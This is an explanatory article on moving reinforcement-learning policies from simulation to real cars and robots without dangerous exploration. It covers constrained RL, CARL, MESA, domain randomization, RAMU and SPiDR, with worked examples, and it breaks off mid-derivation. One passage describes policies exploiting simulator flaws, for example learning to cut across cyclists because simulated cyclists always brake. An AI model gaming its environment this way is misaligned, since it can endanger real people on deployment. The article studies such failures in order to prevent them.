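# Moving reinforcement learning from simulation to real roads and robots without dangerous exploration

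## Why trial and error is dangerous outside a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical score, called the reward. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists drone controllers that outflew human champions among the method's successes. Those controllers did much of their learning in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage. A car or robot learning by trial and error in the physical world can break things and hurt people.

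*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that has to learn a right turn in a simulated town. At each step, the agent receives the state (the car's position, velocity and steering angle) and chooses an action (a steering angle and a speed). The reward at each step is minus the remaining distance to the goal, measured along the street grid, with a bonus of 100 for arriving. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Catastrophic states are those the car must not enter, which in this task are the ones where it touches the edge of the road. A tight turn near the corner brings the car close to those states, but it also earns a high reward if it succeeds.

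### Why the learner has to fail

The car must learn which turns are good by trying them. At each step it can take the action it currently rates highest, or it can explore by trying one whose results are still unknown. Without exploration, the car may settle on the first turn that works, such as a slow loop around the far side of the junction, and never find a better one.

Couldn't the car explore and skip the crashes? Not with ordinary learning, because crashing is how it finds out that an action leads to a crash. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a standard rule for updating the agent's estimate of the reward it can expect from a given state onwards:

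new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward received + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor, typically just below 1, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The reward and the next state come from experience.

Suppose the car's estimated value is 60 for a tight line past the corner and 40 for a wide, slow line, and that η is 0.1. Suppose the tight line always ends in a collision, which brings no reward and ends the run. The estimate for the tight line falls from 60 to 54 after one collision, to 48.6 after two, and to 43.7 after three. The car switches to the wide line only after the fourth collision, when the estimate drops to 39.4. It takes no random actions in these runs, because it always chooses the line with the higher estimate. A heavy penalty for crashing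 would make the car switch sooner, but it would still have to crash once to receive the penalty.

*Trial without Error* (2017), an early paper on human supervision of learning agents, also explains that training is dangerous because the system has not yet learned to avoid actions that do serious harm. Tangri and Calliess (2026) state in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that a system exploring the environment where it will actually work must visit harmful states to learn to avoid them.

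Deliberate exploration increases the danger. In its simplest form, the agent takes its best-rated action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. A car that made ten decisions a second, 1% of them random, would take 360 random actions an hour.

Most of the 360 random actions would be harmless. At 30 km/h a car covers about 80 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so one random action only twitches the wheel. But the car learns little about turning from twitches, and Murphy describes a variant in which the agent holds a random action for several steps. If it holds one for a second, the car travels about eight metres at an arbitrary steering angle, which may well take it out of its lane. Even if only one random action in 10,000 led to a collision, the car would crash about every 28 hours.

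Twenty-eight hours is very little training. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator, reported a run of 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving at ten steps a second. That was a small amount of data for the time, when runs of hundreds of millions of steps were common. If 1% of actions are random, 10 million steps contain 100,000 random actions. Designers can lower this rate during training, but then the car acts most randomly at the start, when its estimates are also at their worst.

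### Who bears the harm

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, define physical safety in robotics by who or what can be harmed: humans, the robot, the objects it handles and its surroundings. For the car at the corner, that means the vehicle, its passengers and everyone else on the street. The company chose to risk its vehicle and a test driver agreed to get in, but a cyclist waiting at the junction never agreed to take part.

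In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Hepner (2023) describe such people as unsuspecting participants in technological experiments that expose them to harm. Borrowing from medical ethics, they ask for stronger informed consent, for developers to keep existing safeguards, and for better reporting when something goes wrong.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was not injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The board named the operator's distraction by her phone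 as the probable cause, and its account does not involve exploration. The case is relevant to reinforcement learning only because it shows that testing unfinished software on a public road can harm people who are not part of the test.

A robot arm in a closed laboratory mostly endangers itself and whatever it is holding. A number of failures that leads to an acceptable repair bill there can therefore be unacceptable where failures endanger people.

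### Safety as a constraint

A designer can discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward, but the size of the penalty then determines how much extra performance makes up for a collision. Suppose a collision loses 50 points and a faster turn gains one point per run. A policy that takes the faster turn and crashes once in a hundred runs gains 100 points and loses 50, so under this reward it is better than a slower policy that never crashes.

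Researchers often keep a separate account for harm instead. Besides the reward, each step carries a cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect over a run, and C(π) for the total cost it can expect, with later amounts discounted in both. The constrained formulation is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The cost limit d is the most harm that the policy may cause on average. A policy that exceeds this limit is unacceptable, however much reward it earns. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, consider this an advantage of the formulation because an agent can no longer earn high reward through harmful behaviour.

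The limit applies to an average, though. If each run ends at its first collision and we ignore discounting, C(π) is the probability of a collision per run. A limit of 0.001 then allows one run in a thousand, on average, to end in a collision. The mathematics doesn't determine what the limit should be, so someone has to choose it.

Wendl and colleagues require the agent to stay within the limit during practice as well as afterwards. If it uses policy π₁ in its first practice run, π₂ in its second and so on up to πₙ, every one of these policies must stay within the limit. If the formula applied only to the finished policy, the agent could crash any number of times while learning. A clumsy turn during practice is tolerable, but a collision counts as much then as it would afterwards.

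An agent can't meet this stricter demand through trial and error alone, because it learns how dangerous a policy is by running it, yet it may run only policies that are safe enough. It needs knowledge from another source. Wendl and colleagues argue that prior knowledge lets an agent anticipate danger without harmful trial and error, and they name two sources, recorded data and simulators.

### What a simulator removes and what it leaves

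Exploration is harmless in a simulator, where a car can hit the kerb a million times. Modern simulators can also run thousands of robots side by side. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in reality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, which is mainly about language-model agents, define the sim-to-real gap as the score in simulation minus the score on the same metric in the real environment. A policy that completes 98% of its right turns in the simulator and 90% on the street has a performance gap of eight percentage points. The distinction is useful because a simulator can be wrong about many things without making a policy perform worse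 in reality. For driving, the simulator's errors fall into three broad groups.

The most familiar gap between simulator and road is in the physics. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which describes a method for moving driving policies from CARLA to a real vehicle, attributes part of the gap to differences in wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delays and tyre-road contact, which make the same steering command produce a different turn. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds tyre temperature, tyre pressure, road surface and vehicle load, and states that modelling all of these effects accurately is infeasible. A car that learned in simulation to clear a corner by a few centimetres may hit it on a real road if a tyre is soft.

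Sensing also differs between simulation and the road. The policy in *Sim2Real-AD* trained on a complete view of the scene from above, supplied directly by the simulator. A real car has to assemble its view from noisy, delayed sensor readings, and a parked van can hide the crossing. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that many simulators add plain random noise of fixed strength to sensor readings, while real noise changes with motion, temperature, lighting and the surface in view.

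The behaviour of other people is probably the hardest thing to simulate accurately. Engineers can measure friction, at least on a given day, but people act differently in different contexts and react to the car. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually reduce them to simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions, and a policy could exploit the wrong assumptions. If every simulated cyclist brakes for a turning car, for example, an agent may learn to turn across cyclists, because doing so saves time and never causes a collision in the simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work done in CARLA, found that the simulated road users remain homogeneous and that many studies include no real test of transfer.

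The cyclist example shows why the gap is worse than random error. Training searches for whatever earns reward, and exploiting a flaw in the simulator can earn it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform superbly in simulation just by exploiting such flaws, and can then endanger people nearby when it is moved to a real robot. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, use the term false confidence for the result, in which a simulator more benign than reality doesn't expose failures that the real system will have. The opposite error, a false alarm, wastes engineers' time on failures that exist only in the simulator.

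Transfer can still succeed, and Aljalbout and colleagues stress that it does not require a perfect copy of the world. But a simulator's accuracy cannot be confirmed from simulation alone. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests, and 76% of them worked on reducing it. They caution that reducing one discrepancy does not establish that the car will behave on the road as it did in simulation. Checking this on the road is also difficult. Showing with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and such tests expose other road users to the failures that the testers are looking for.

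### Safety-critical adaptation

Simulators are harmless but imperfect, so an agent can train in one first and then finish learning on real streets, where the experience is accurate but mistakes are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues formalized this idea in 2020 as safety-critical adaptation. In the first phase, pretraining, the agent practises in source environments, such as simulators, where failures do no harm and a collision generally does not end the run. In the second phase, it adapts to a target environment, where failures have serious consequences and a collision ends the run at once. The target usually falls outside the range of conditions the agent practised in. In the turning task, for example, the widest target car is twice as wide as the widest car in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues judge a method by how much reward it reaches in the target environment, how quickly, and with how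 few catastrophes.

They compare the agent to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car. She does not know how sharply it brakes or how wide it is, so she drives slowly and takes wide turns until she gets used to it. She can do this because she already knows what a collision is and roughly what leads to one.

An agent that learns safely from scratch must discover what is dangerous while it learns the task, in the same environment. In safety-critical adaptation, the agent learns most of the dangers beforehand, in source environments where mistakes are harmless. This is an easier problem, but it assumes that the dangers in the target environment resemble those in the sources. An agent that has practised around simulated kerbs can estimate the danger of kerbs well, but it has no reliable estimate for trams if no tram ever appeared in the simulation.

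Researchers have developed four main ways to deal with dangerous exploration. The first is to adapt cautiously in the target environment using risk estimates from earlier practice, as Zhang and colleagues do with their algorithm CARL. The second, called zero-shot transfer, is to finish all learning in simulation and run the policy on the real machine with no further training. The third is to let the agent learn on the real machine while a human or an automatic controller can replace its action with a safer one. The fourth, used by Tangri and Calliess, is to keep an accepted baseline policy in control until data recorded under it show that a new policy is safe.

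## Adapting cautiously with risk learned in earlier environments

A driver in an unfamiliar rental car shows why it can make sense to let an agent finish its learning on the real road. She knows from earlier cars roughly how much width and stopping distance vary, so she can start by driving as though this car were as wide and as slow to stop as any of them. Zhang and colleagues propose training an agent in many different environments so that it can be similarly careful from its first action in a new one.

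A policy that never adapts has a limitation that more practice can't remove, as Han and Feng (2026) prove in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. Suppose two cars reach the same corner in the same observed state. The narrow car should turn tightly, the wide one should swing out, and the wrong choice lowers expected reward by at least δ. A policy that sees only the current state must turn tightly with the same probability p in both cars. It loses at least (1 − p)δ in the narrow car and pδ in the wide one, and the larger of these losses is at least δ/2. The policy needs information about which car it is in, which it can get only from the car itself.

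The agent has to gather this information where mistakes can hurt someone, so it relies heavily on risk estimates learned in earlier environments. Zhang and colleagues called an early form of the approach RADA, short for risk-averse domain adaptation. RADA trained predictive models across a population of source environments. In a new environment, it chose the action whose worst predicted outcome was best. They tested RADA in a driving environment with vehicles of different sizes. CARL, or Cautious Adaptation in RL, keeps the two stages but measures risk differently.

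### How CARL learns and plans

CARL learns to predict what its actions will do, then plans with those predictions. It builds on PETS, a planning method that Chua and colleagues published in 2018.

In the driving task, each pretraining episode gives the agent a car with a random width between 0.05 and 0.10 in the simulator's units, and the width is hidden from the agent. An ensemble of five neural networks learns from the same pool of episodes. Each network takes the current state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where there is less training data, so the size of the difference serves as an estimate of model uncertainty. Because the width is hidden, the predictions must also cover what cars of different widths would do. Zhang and colleagues plotted the predicted paths for one fixed series of actions against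 the true paths of cars of various widths, and the two matched more closely as pretraining went on.

To choose an action, the planner draws 400 candidate sequences of 25 actions each. It scores them, keeps the best 40, and searches again near those. It then executes only the first action of the best sequence it found, observes the new state, and plans again.

The scoring works by simulation inside the learned models. For each candidate sequence A, the planner starts N imaginary copies of the car, called particles. It draws each particle's next state from the predicted distribution, feeds that state back into the models, and repeats this to the end of the sequence. Particle i finishes with a total reward rᵢ, and the ordinary score is the mean:

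R(A) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

During pretraining the agent plans with this mean, and there is no limit on how often it may crash. In the target environment it switches to a cautious score. It also adds its new experience to the pretraining data and continues training the dynamics models on both, because Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the old data made adaptation more stable. As the models learn about the new car, the range of their predictions narrows and fewer plans are rated as risky, so the agent becomes bolder even though its caution setting stays the same.

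### Two rules for caution

One version of CARL guards against low reward. It counts only the worse outcomes of each plan:

R_γ(A) = (sum of rᵢ over particles at or below the (100 − γ)th percentile) / N

The caution parameter γ ranges from 0 to 100. At 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 by rule of thumb, and at that setting only the worst half of the outcomes counts.

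Suppose four particles predict rewards of −60, 90, 100 and 110 for a tight turn, and 48, 49, 51 and 52 for a wide one. The means are 60 and 50, so the ordinary planner chooses the tight turn. Under the worst-half rule, the tight turn scores (−60 + 90)/4 = 7.5 and the wide turn scores (48 + 49)/4 = 24.25, so the cautious planner chooses the wide turn. The rule sums two predictions but divides by four, so the scores are half the true averages of the bad outcomes, 15 and 48.5. This doesn't change the choice, because every plan is divided by the same number. RADA would have compared the lowest predictions, −60 and 48.

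This rule is convenient because it needs only the reward, but it can't detect danger that doesn't lower the reward. For example, a car that cuts a corner with two wheels on the kerb may still earn a very high reward.

The other version therefore predicts catastrophe separately. It needs source environments that label each state as catastrophic or safe, and the networks learn to predict the label. For each step of a plan, the planner takes the fraction of networks that put the probability of catastrophe above a threshold β, normally 0.5. It adds these fractions over all the steps to get g(A), and the score becomes:

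R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ g(A)

Suppose that two of the five networks predict a catastrophe at one step of the tight turn, three at the next and four at the one after. Then g(A) is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.8. Zhang and colleagues call g(A) a predicted probability, but it can exceed 1 because it is a sum over time steps. They set the weight λ to 10,000 times the number of networks, or 50,000 for five. The penalty λg(A) is therefore 90,000, which lowers the tight turn's score from 60 to −89,940. If no network predicts a catastrophe on the wide turn, its score stays at 50.

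The weight is so large that one network's warning about one step subtracts 10,000 points, while reaching the goal adds a bonus of 100. In practice, the planner chooses the plan with the fewest warnings and uses reward to break ties. But because of the threshold, a plan receives no penalty even if all five networks estimate a 45% chance of collision.

### Four tests in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four tasks. In each of them the target lay partly or wholly outside the range of pretraining.

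| Task | Pretraining | Hardest target | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a moving cart | Pole lengths 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Half-cheetah: make a two-legged robot run | One of several joints disabled | Front foot disabled, not used in pretraining | Head touches the floor |
| Duckietown: turn right in a small town | Car widths 0.05 to 0.10 | Width 0.20 | Car touches the road boundary |
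| Ball manipulation: rotate two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

The most useful baseline is plain fine-tuning, which pretrains and updates the same kind of models but always plans with the mean. In Zhang and colleagues' code repository, *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), it differs from the worst-half version only in the percentile used at test time, so a difference in results can be attributed to caution. The other two baselines received more pretraining than CARL. Robust adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the agent while it trains, received 2 or 20 times as many episodes, and a meta-learning method, which trains a policy to adapt quickly, received 1,500 times as many. Both were unstable in training on some tasks, and Zhang and colleagues left out the results for those tasks.

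The experiments averaged results over ten random seeds and allowed ten adaptation episodes (fifteen in the ball task), each with 35 runs. The reward measure is the best episode so far, which can never fall, so the count of catastrophes is a better measure of safety. That count is hard to convert into a rate because the main text describes ten adaptation episodes for cartpole and driving, while an appendix caption describes six evaluation points with five runs each.

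Driving gave the clearest success. With the widest car, CARL with the catastrophe penalty was the only method to complete the turn. It collided much less often than the other methods, which hit the boundary in nearly every episode, and it improved as it adapted. It drove slowly and took the corner wide. In some runs it swung out very far, backed up and then finished the turn. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same network weights with and without the penalty on a car of width 0.15, the planner without the penalty clipped the corner.

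The penalty version's caution made it score slightly lower than the best alternatives on cartpole and driving targets within the pretraining range.

On half-cheetah, the penalty version reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes, compared with nearly 1,200 for plain fine-tuning and only about 750 for the worst-half version. In the ball task, the penalty version dropped the balls less often than plain fine-tuning at all six sizes, but the worst-half version dropped them more often. This may be because the task used only three networks, each giving a single prediction instead of a distribution, which left little spread for picking out a worst half.

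At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every adaptation episode. CARL earned more reward because it kept the pole up for longer before it fell, but in a car, delaying a collision by a few seconds does not prevent it.

Every target environment was a simulation and differed from the sources in something that pretraining had already varied, such as width or pole length. A real street would differ in ways that nobody had thought to vary, and these experiments didn't test how CARL would perform under such differences.

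### Learning risk from old records

CARL needs source environments where it can practise and crash, but an operator may have logs of past accidents instead. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) learns the risk estimate from recorded data alone. It trains a safety critic, a network that takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted probability of a later safety violation.

MESA has three phases:

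1. It trains the critic on records from several environments by meta-learning, which here means searching for starting parameters from which a few updates will suit the critic to a new environment.
2. It makes those updates with a smaller set of records from the target environment.
3. The agent learns its task in the target environment, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold.

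In five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, MESA cut violations by up to half while performing the tasks about as well as earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on robots with disabled joints. In simple navigation, a critic trained on all the pooled records did nearly as well. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because safe behaviour there hardly depends on how the robot responds to commands.

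The second phase is the weak point, because the records from the target environment have to include violations. For half-cheetah, a random policy had produced 40,000 recorded steps there, about 2,400 of them violations. The records for a four-legged robot included 11,200 violations. MESA still worked with a quarter of the half-cheetah data, which would contain about 600 violations at the same rate, but it performed worse with an eighth. On real hardware, somebody would have to let the robot hit the floor in its new condition before the careful learning began, and MESA halves only the violations that come afterwards.

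Luo and colleagues also tested CARL, which did best of all the methods in one navigation task but made little progress in the other. In the tasks with disabled joints, it generally respected the safety constraints, but mainly because it made so little progress. They think CARL's planner was the likely cause. One of the disabled-joint tasks was adapted from the half-cheetah experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had reported a reward of 1,400 for CARL, so its earlier success seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

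### Changing the level of caution during deployment

In CARL the caution setting is fixed, and the agent becomes less cautious only because its predictions narrow. Han and Feng adjust the setting itself. They train in 2,048 simulated environments, where an encoder network compresses the agent's recent experience into a few numbers, z, that describe the environment. The policy receives z along with the current state. Two other networks predict the full distributions of future reward and future cost. In the target environment, z starts as a guess and improves as the agent collects data.

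The caution level η sets which part of the cost distribution is averaged. Suppose an action has four equally likely costs, 0, 2, 8 and 30, and the cost limit is 10. At η = 0 all four are averaged, which gives 10, so the action is acceptable. At η = 0.5 only the upper half is averaged, which gives 19, so the method adjusts the action to lower its cost. Deployment starts with a high η, which then falls as z becomes more accurate.

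Han and Feng derive a condition for how cautious the agent must be. Let ε(N) be the expected error in z after N observed transitions, and let L be the most that expected cost can change per unit of error. A mistaken z can then add at most L × ε(N) to the cost. The policy stays within its limit if caution saves at least that much:

Δ(η) ≥ L × ε(N)

Here Δ(η) is the reduction in expected cost from acting at caution level η. With L = 4 and an early error of 0.5, caution has to reduce expected cost by 2 units. Once the error has shrunk to 0.1, a reduction of 0.4 is enough.

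The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that the real environment falls within the range of the training simulations and that the policy already meets its limit in all of them. Nobody can measure L or ε(N) directly on the road, so Han and Feng estimate both in simulation. Their method allows pessimistic estimates, but their implementation uses the median. The theorem also guarantees a safe caution level only after some minimum number of real transitions, so it doesn't cover the first moments in an unfamiliar car.

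In one of their two experimental tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or hitting objects. With a cost limit of 10, their method averaged 8.9 in the unfamiliar environments. SPiDR, which builds pessimism into training, averaged 11.2, and domain randomization, which trains across varied simulators, averaged 35.9. The safe behaviour earned less reward. A policy trained under one standard condition earned nearly twice as much, but its cost was three times the limit.

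Most of the improvement came from identifying the environment. With the encoder but without the adjustable caution level, the average cost was 10.1. Adjusting caution reduced it to 8.9, bringing it below the limit. The adjustment matters most early on, when z still represents the environment poorly.

In the other task, the policy controlled the throttle and brakes of one car in a line of traffic. The cost measured how quickly the gaps to neighbouring cars were closing. The method averaged 16.8 and SPiDR 18.5, both under the limit of 20, but rewards varied too much between runs to show which earned more. Here too the target was a simulator with different settings, although Han and Feng refer to real-world deployment. Some of those settings were outside the training range. For example, braking force was 0.5 to 1.0 times its standard value in training and 0.2 to 0.5 times in deployment. The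 theorem doesn't cover such a change, so it is encouraging that the average cost stayed below the limit.

### Does disagreement mark danger?

CARL uses the spread of its models' predictions as a warning, which works only if the models disagree when the agent is about to do harm. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. For example, if no tram appeared in pretraining, five networks may all predict an empty street.

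Zhang and colleagues made CARL more cautious by lowering the threshold β from 0.5 to 0.25, so that weaker warnings counted. In the driving task, to avoid the dangers it predicted, the agent often refused to turn. It then sometimes ran into other road boundaries, which it had never met in pretraining and couldn't predict. The penalty counts only networks that predict a catastrophe, so it gives no warning when all of them wrongly predict safety.

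Going slowly and turning wide are forms of caution that a designer can foresee, but *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) argues that nobody can anticipate every situation, or what careful behaviour would look like in it. It proposes an algorithm for agents that learn cautious behaviour for themselves, and presents a series of tasks in which the cautious action becomes less and less obvious.

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of models to imitate an expert driver in one simulated town and tested it on unfamiliar roads. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement among the ensemble's models gave a useful warning of crashes, but the likelihood computed by a single model did not.

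Acting on the warning was harder. Choosing the plan with the best worst case across the ensemble raised the success rate at roundabouts to only 42%, from 20% for the best earlier methods. Planning for the worst case may not have been the main cause of the gain, since averaging over the models gave 38% at roundabouts and did better than the worst-case rule on hills, with 97.5% against 87.5%. Filos and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware planning is not always enough, and they add a version that gets help from an expert driver when the models disagree strongly.

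Disagreement can also rank risks correctly but be wrong about their size. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested how well measures of disagreement track a model's true errors on data gathered by other policies, and reported rank and linear correlation separately. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, made a similar comparison on a published model of a four-legged robot. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so errors were usually larger where the model's five members disagreed more. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model.

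CARL's worst-half rule depends on how large the spreads in predicted reward are, as well as on which action has the larger one. Suppose each predicted reward in the two-turn example were one fifth as far from the mean for its turn. The tight turn's predictions become 36, 66, 68 and 70, and the wide turn's become 49.6, 49.8, 50.2 and 50.4. The tight turn still has the larger spread, but its worst-half score is now 25.5, against 24.85 for the wide turn, so the cautious planner takes the tight turn.

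Singh measured a larger shortfall. Even one step ahead, the spread needed to be 6.6 times wider to cover the right share of errors. Part of the cause was specific to that model, whose five members shared most of their parameters and received the same averaged prediction at every step. CARL uses separate networks and follows each particle separately. When Singh trained five members independently, their typical one-step error was only about 1.6 times what their spread implied, though this estimate rests on four stretches of data. A shortfall of that size would not change the choice between the two turns.

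In the published model, the correction needed for the shortfall grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps, or two seconds of the robot's movement. A fixed increase in the planner's caution that suits the next step would therefore be far too weak by the end of a longer plan. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on falls or collisions is unknown.

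## Finishing all learning in simulation

An agent using CARL would finish its learning on the real road, where even a cautious learner may crash. Zero-shot transfer avoids learning on the road by freezing the policy after training in simulation.

There is a strong case for finishing all learning in simulation. The real car never tries an action just to see what happens, so its exploration never endangers the cyclist at the junction. This trivially meets the requirement that every practice policy stay within the cost limit, because no practice policy drives a real car. The finished policy also stays fixed, so a test team can examine the exact network that will go into service, whereas a network that keeps learning may behave differently the day after it passes.

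Simulators can also supply far more failures than the real world could. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At ten steps a second, a real car would need more than seven months of non-stop driving to match that. A test fleet may rarely meet a child running out from behind a parked van, but a simulator can stage the scene thousands of times and let the car fail in most of them. Driving policies trained by self-play, in which copies of the policy control the other cars, rely heavily on this abundance.

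The drawback is that a frozen policy cannot learn from differences between the simulator and the real world after deployment, so training has to prepare it for a machine and a road that nobody can describe exactly.

### Training across many simulators

The usual preparation is domain randomization. Engineers choose which properties of the simulator to vary and set a range for each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists textures, friction, mass and latency as examples. Each simulated copy of the car gets its own values, sampled from these ranges, and a single policy trains on all the copies. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as a range of simulators broad enough to include the real world.

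A frozen policy can still adjust a little if its input includes recent observations. If the car has been slow to respond to the brakes, for example, the network can brake earlier next time without any change to its weights. This partly answers Han and Feng's objection that a policy whose only input is the current state must treat narrow and wide cars alike. For simplicity, As and colleagues still use policies of that kind.

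With a cost limit, domain randomization becomes:

maximise the average of R_ξ(π) subject to the average of C_ξ(π) ≤ d

Here ξ stands for one set of physical settings, and both averages run over the simulators. Suppose a policy's expected cost is 2, 4, 6 and 28 in four equally likely simulators, and the limit is 10. The average is 10, so the policy passes. If the real car resembles the fourth simulator, the policy's expected cost will be nearly three times the limit.

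Training in simulation can produce an unsafe policy even when there are no differences between simulators to average over. As and colleagues construct an example in which all the simulators are identical and very close to reality, yet the policy is still unsafe. In one version, a bold action leads to a costly state 60% of the time in simulation, and a mild action does so 50% of the time. Both figures are ten percentage points higher in reality, and the safety limit allows 60%. Training selects the bold action because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, but in reality it leads to the costly state 70% of the time. The mild action would have met the limit in reality, but the agent has no reason to prefer it in simulation.

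Wider ranges do not necessarily help either. In a simulated racing task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke its limit when moved to a more realistic simulator.

### Preparing for the worst simulator

Robust reinforcement learning optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. In the four-simulator example, the policy would have to bring the 28 down to 10, even if this lowered its reward in the other three.

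A policy that must be safe in every simulator in a set will be over-cautious, and how much depends on which conditions the engineers include. The highest speed at which a car can hold a bend is √(μgr), where μ is the grip of the tyres, g is gravitational acceleration and r is the radius of the bend. For a bend with a 20-metre radius, this gives about 42 km/h on a road with a grip of 0.7 and about 16 km/h on ice with a grip of 0.1. If the simulators include ice and the policy cannot tell ice from dry road, it has to take every such bend at 16 km/h, even when the road is dry.

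Worst-case training is also hard to do. The algorithm has to keep searching for the worst environment as the policy changes, often through the kind of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues found unstable. A cost limit makes this harder because the environment that is worst for reward may not be the worst for cost.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proposes RAMU, a compromise between training for the average case and training for the worst case. RAMU starts from a probability distribution over possible models of the environment and gives extra weight to those with worse outcomes at every step. For example, it can average only the worst half. If four equally likely models give costs of 2, 4, 6 and 28, the result is 17, between the plain average of 10 and the worst case of 28.

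Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to guarding against an opponent who may change the models' probabilities within set bounds. In the example, the opponent may at most double each probability, so it puts all the weight on the two worst models, which again gives 17. Their algorithm does not have to search for that opponent, and it needs data from only one training environment, which matters when engineers have no fast simulator to vary.

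### How SPiDR penalises disagreement

SPiDR keeps domain randomization and makes the cost pessimistic. It rests on a bound that As and colleagues prove for the cost of a policy on the real system:

C_real(π) ≤ average of C_ξ(π) + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average of D_ξ

D_ξ measures how far simulator ξ's prediction of the next state is from what the real system would do, averaged over the situations the policy reaches in simulation. The measure is a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn the simulator's distribution over next states into the real one. L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The discount factor γ enters because small errors accumulate over a run.

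If γ is 0.99, then γ/(1 − γ) is 99. With L at 2 units of cost per metre and simulators that misplace the car by one centimetre per step on average, the second term is 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98. A policy with a simulated cost of 8 then has a real cost of at most 9.98, just inside a limit of 10. With an error of two centimetres, the bound rises to 11.96, so it no longer guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, although the policy may still do so.

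The trouble is that nobody can calculate D_ξ without data from the real machine, and L is unknown too. As and colleagues therefore substitute something that they can measure in simulation. They give the same state and action to n simulators with different settings, and calculate how much the predicted next states vary:

v(s, a) = the variance of the n predictions, summed over all components of the state

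Training then uses the penalised cost c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the pessimism.

Suppose four simulators predict sideways speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second for a gentle action, which have a variance of 0.005. For a violent action they predict 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which have a variance of 0.2. With λ = 10, the penalties are 0.05 and 2. If the penalty for a collision is 1, one step of the violent action is penalized as much as two collisions, even if the car hits nothing.

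SPiDR compares the simulators themselves, and only during training, whereas CARL relies on disagreement between learned networks in the target environment. The policy deployed on the robot is an ordinary network, and the same reinforcement learning algorithms can train it.

With only one simulator (n = 1), there is no disagreement to measure, so the penalty vanishes and SPiDR reduces to plain domain randomization. When As and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 128 on three simulated walking and running tasks, the policies trained with 8 or more simulators met the limit in all three. Training took only slightly longer than usual with up to 32 simulators.

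### What the guarantee leaves out

A theorem by As and colleagues guarantees that a policy trained with the exact mismatch penalty will meet its limit on the real system. The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included, that the mismatch is finite, and that expected future cost changes smoothly with the state. The last assumption fits collisions poorly, because a centimetre can separate a safe pass from a crash. L, the bound on how sharply expected future cost changes with the state, can then be very large, which makes the penalty large as well.

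The algorithm uses λv in place of the exact penalty, so As and colleagues need a further result. With high probability, for any given state and action:

worst D_ξ ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows

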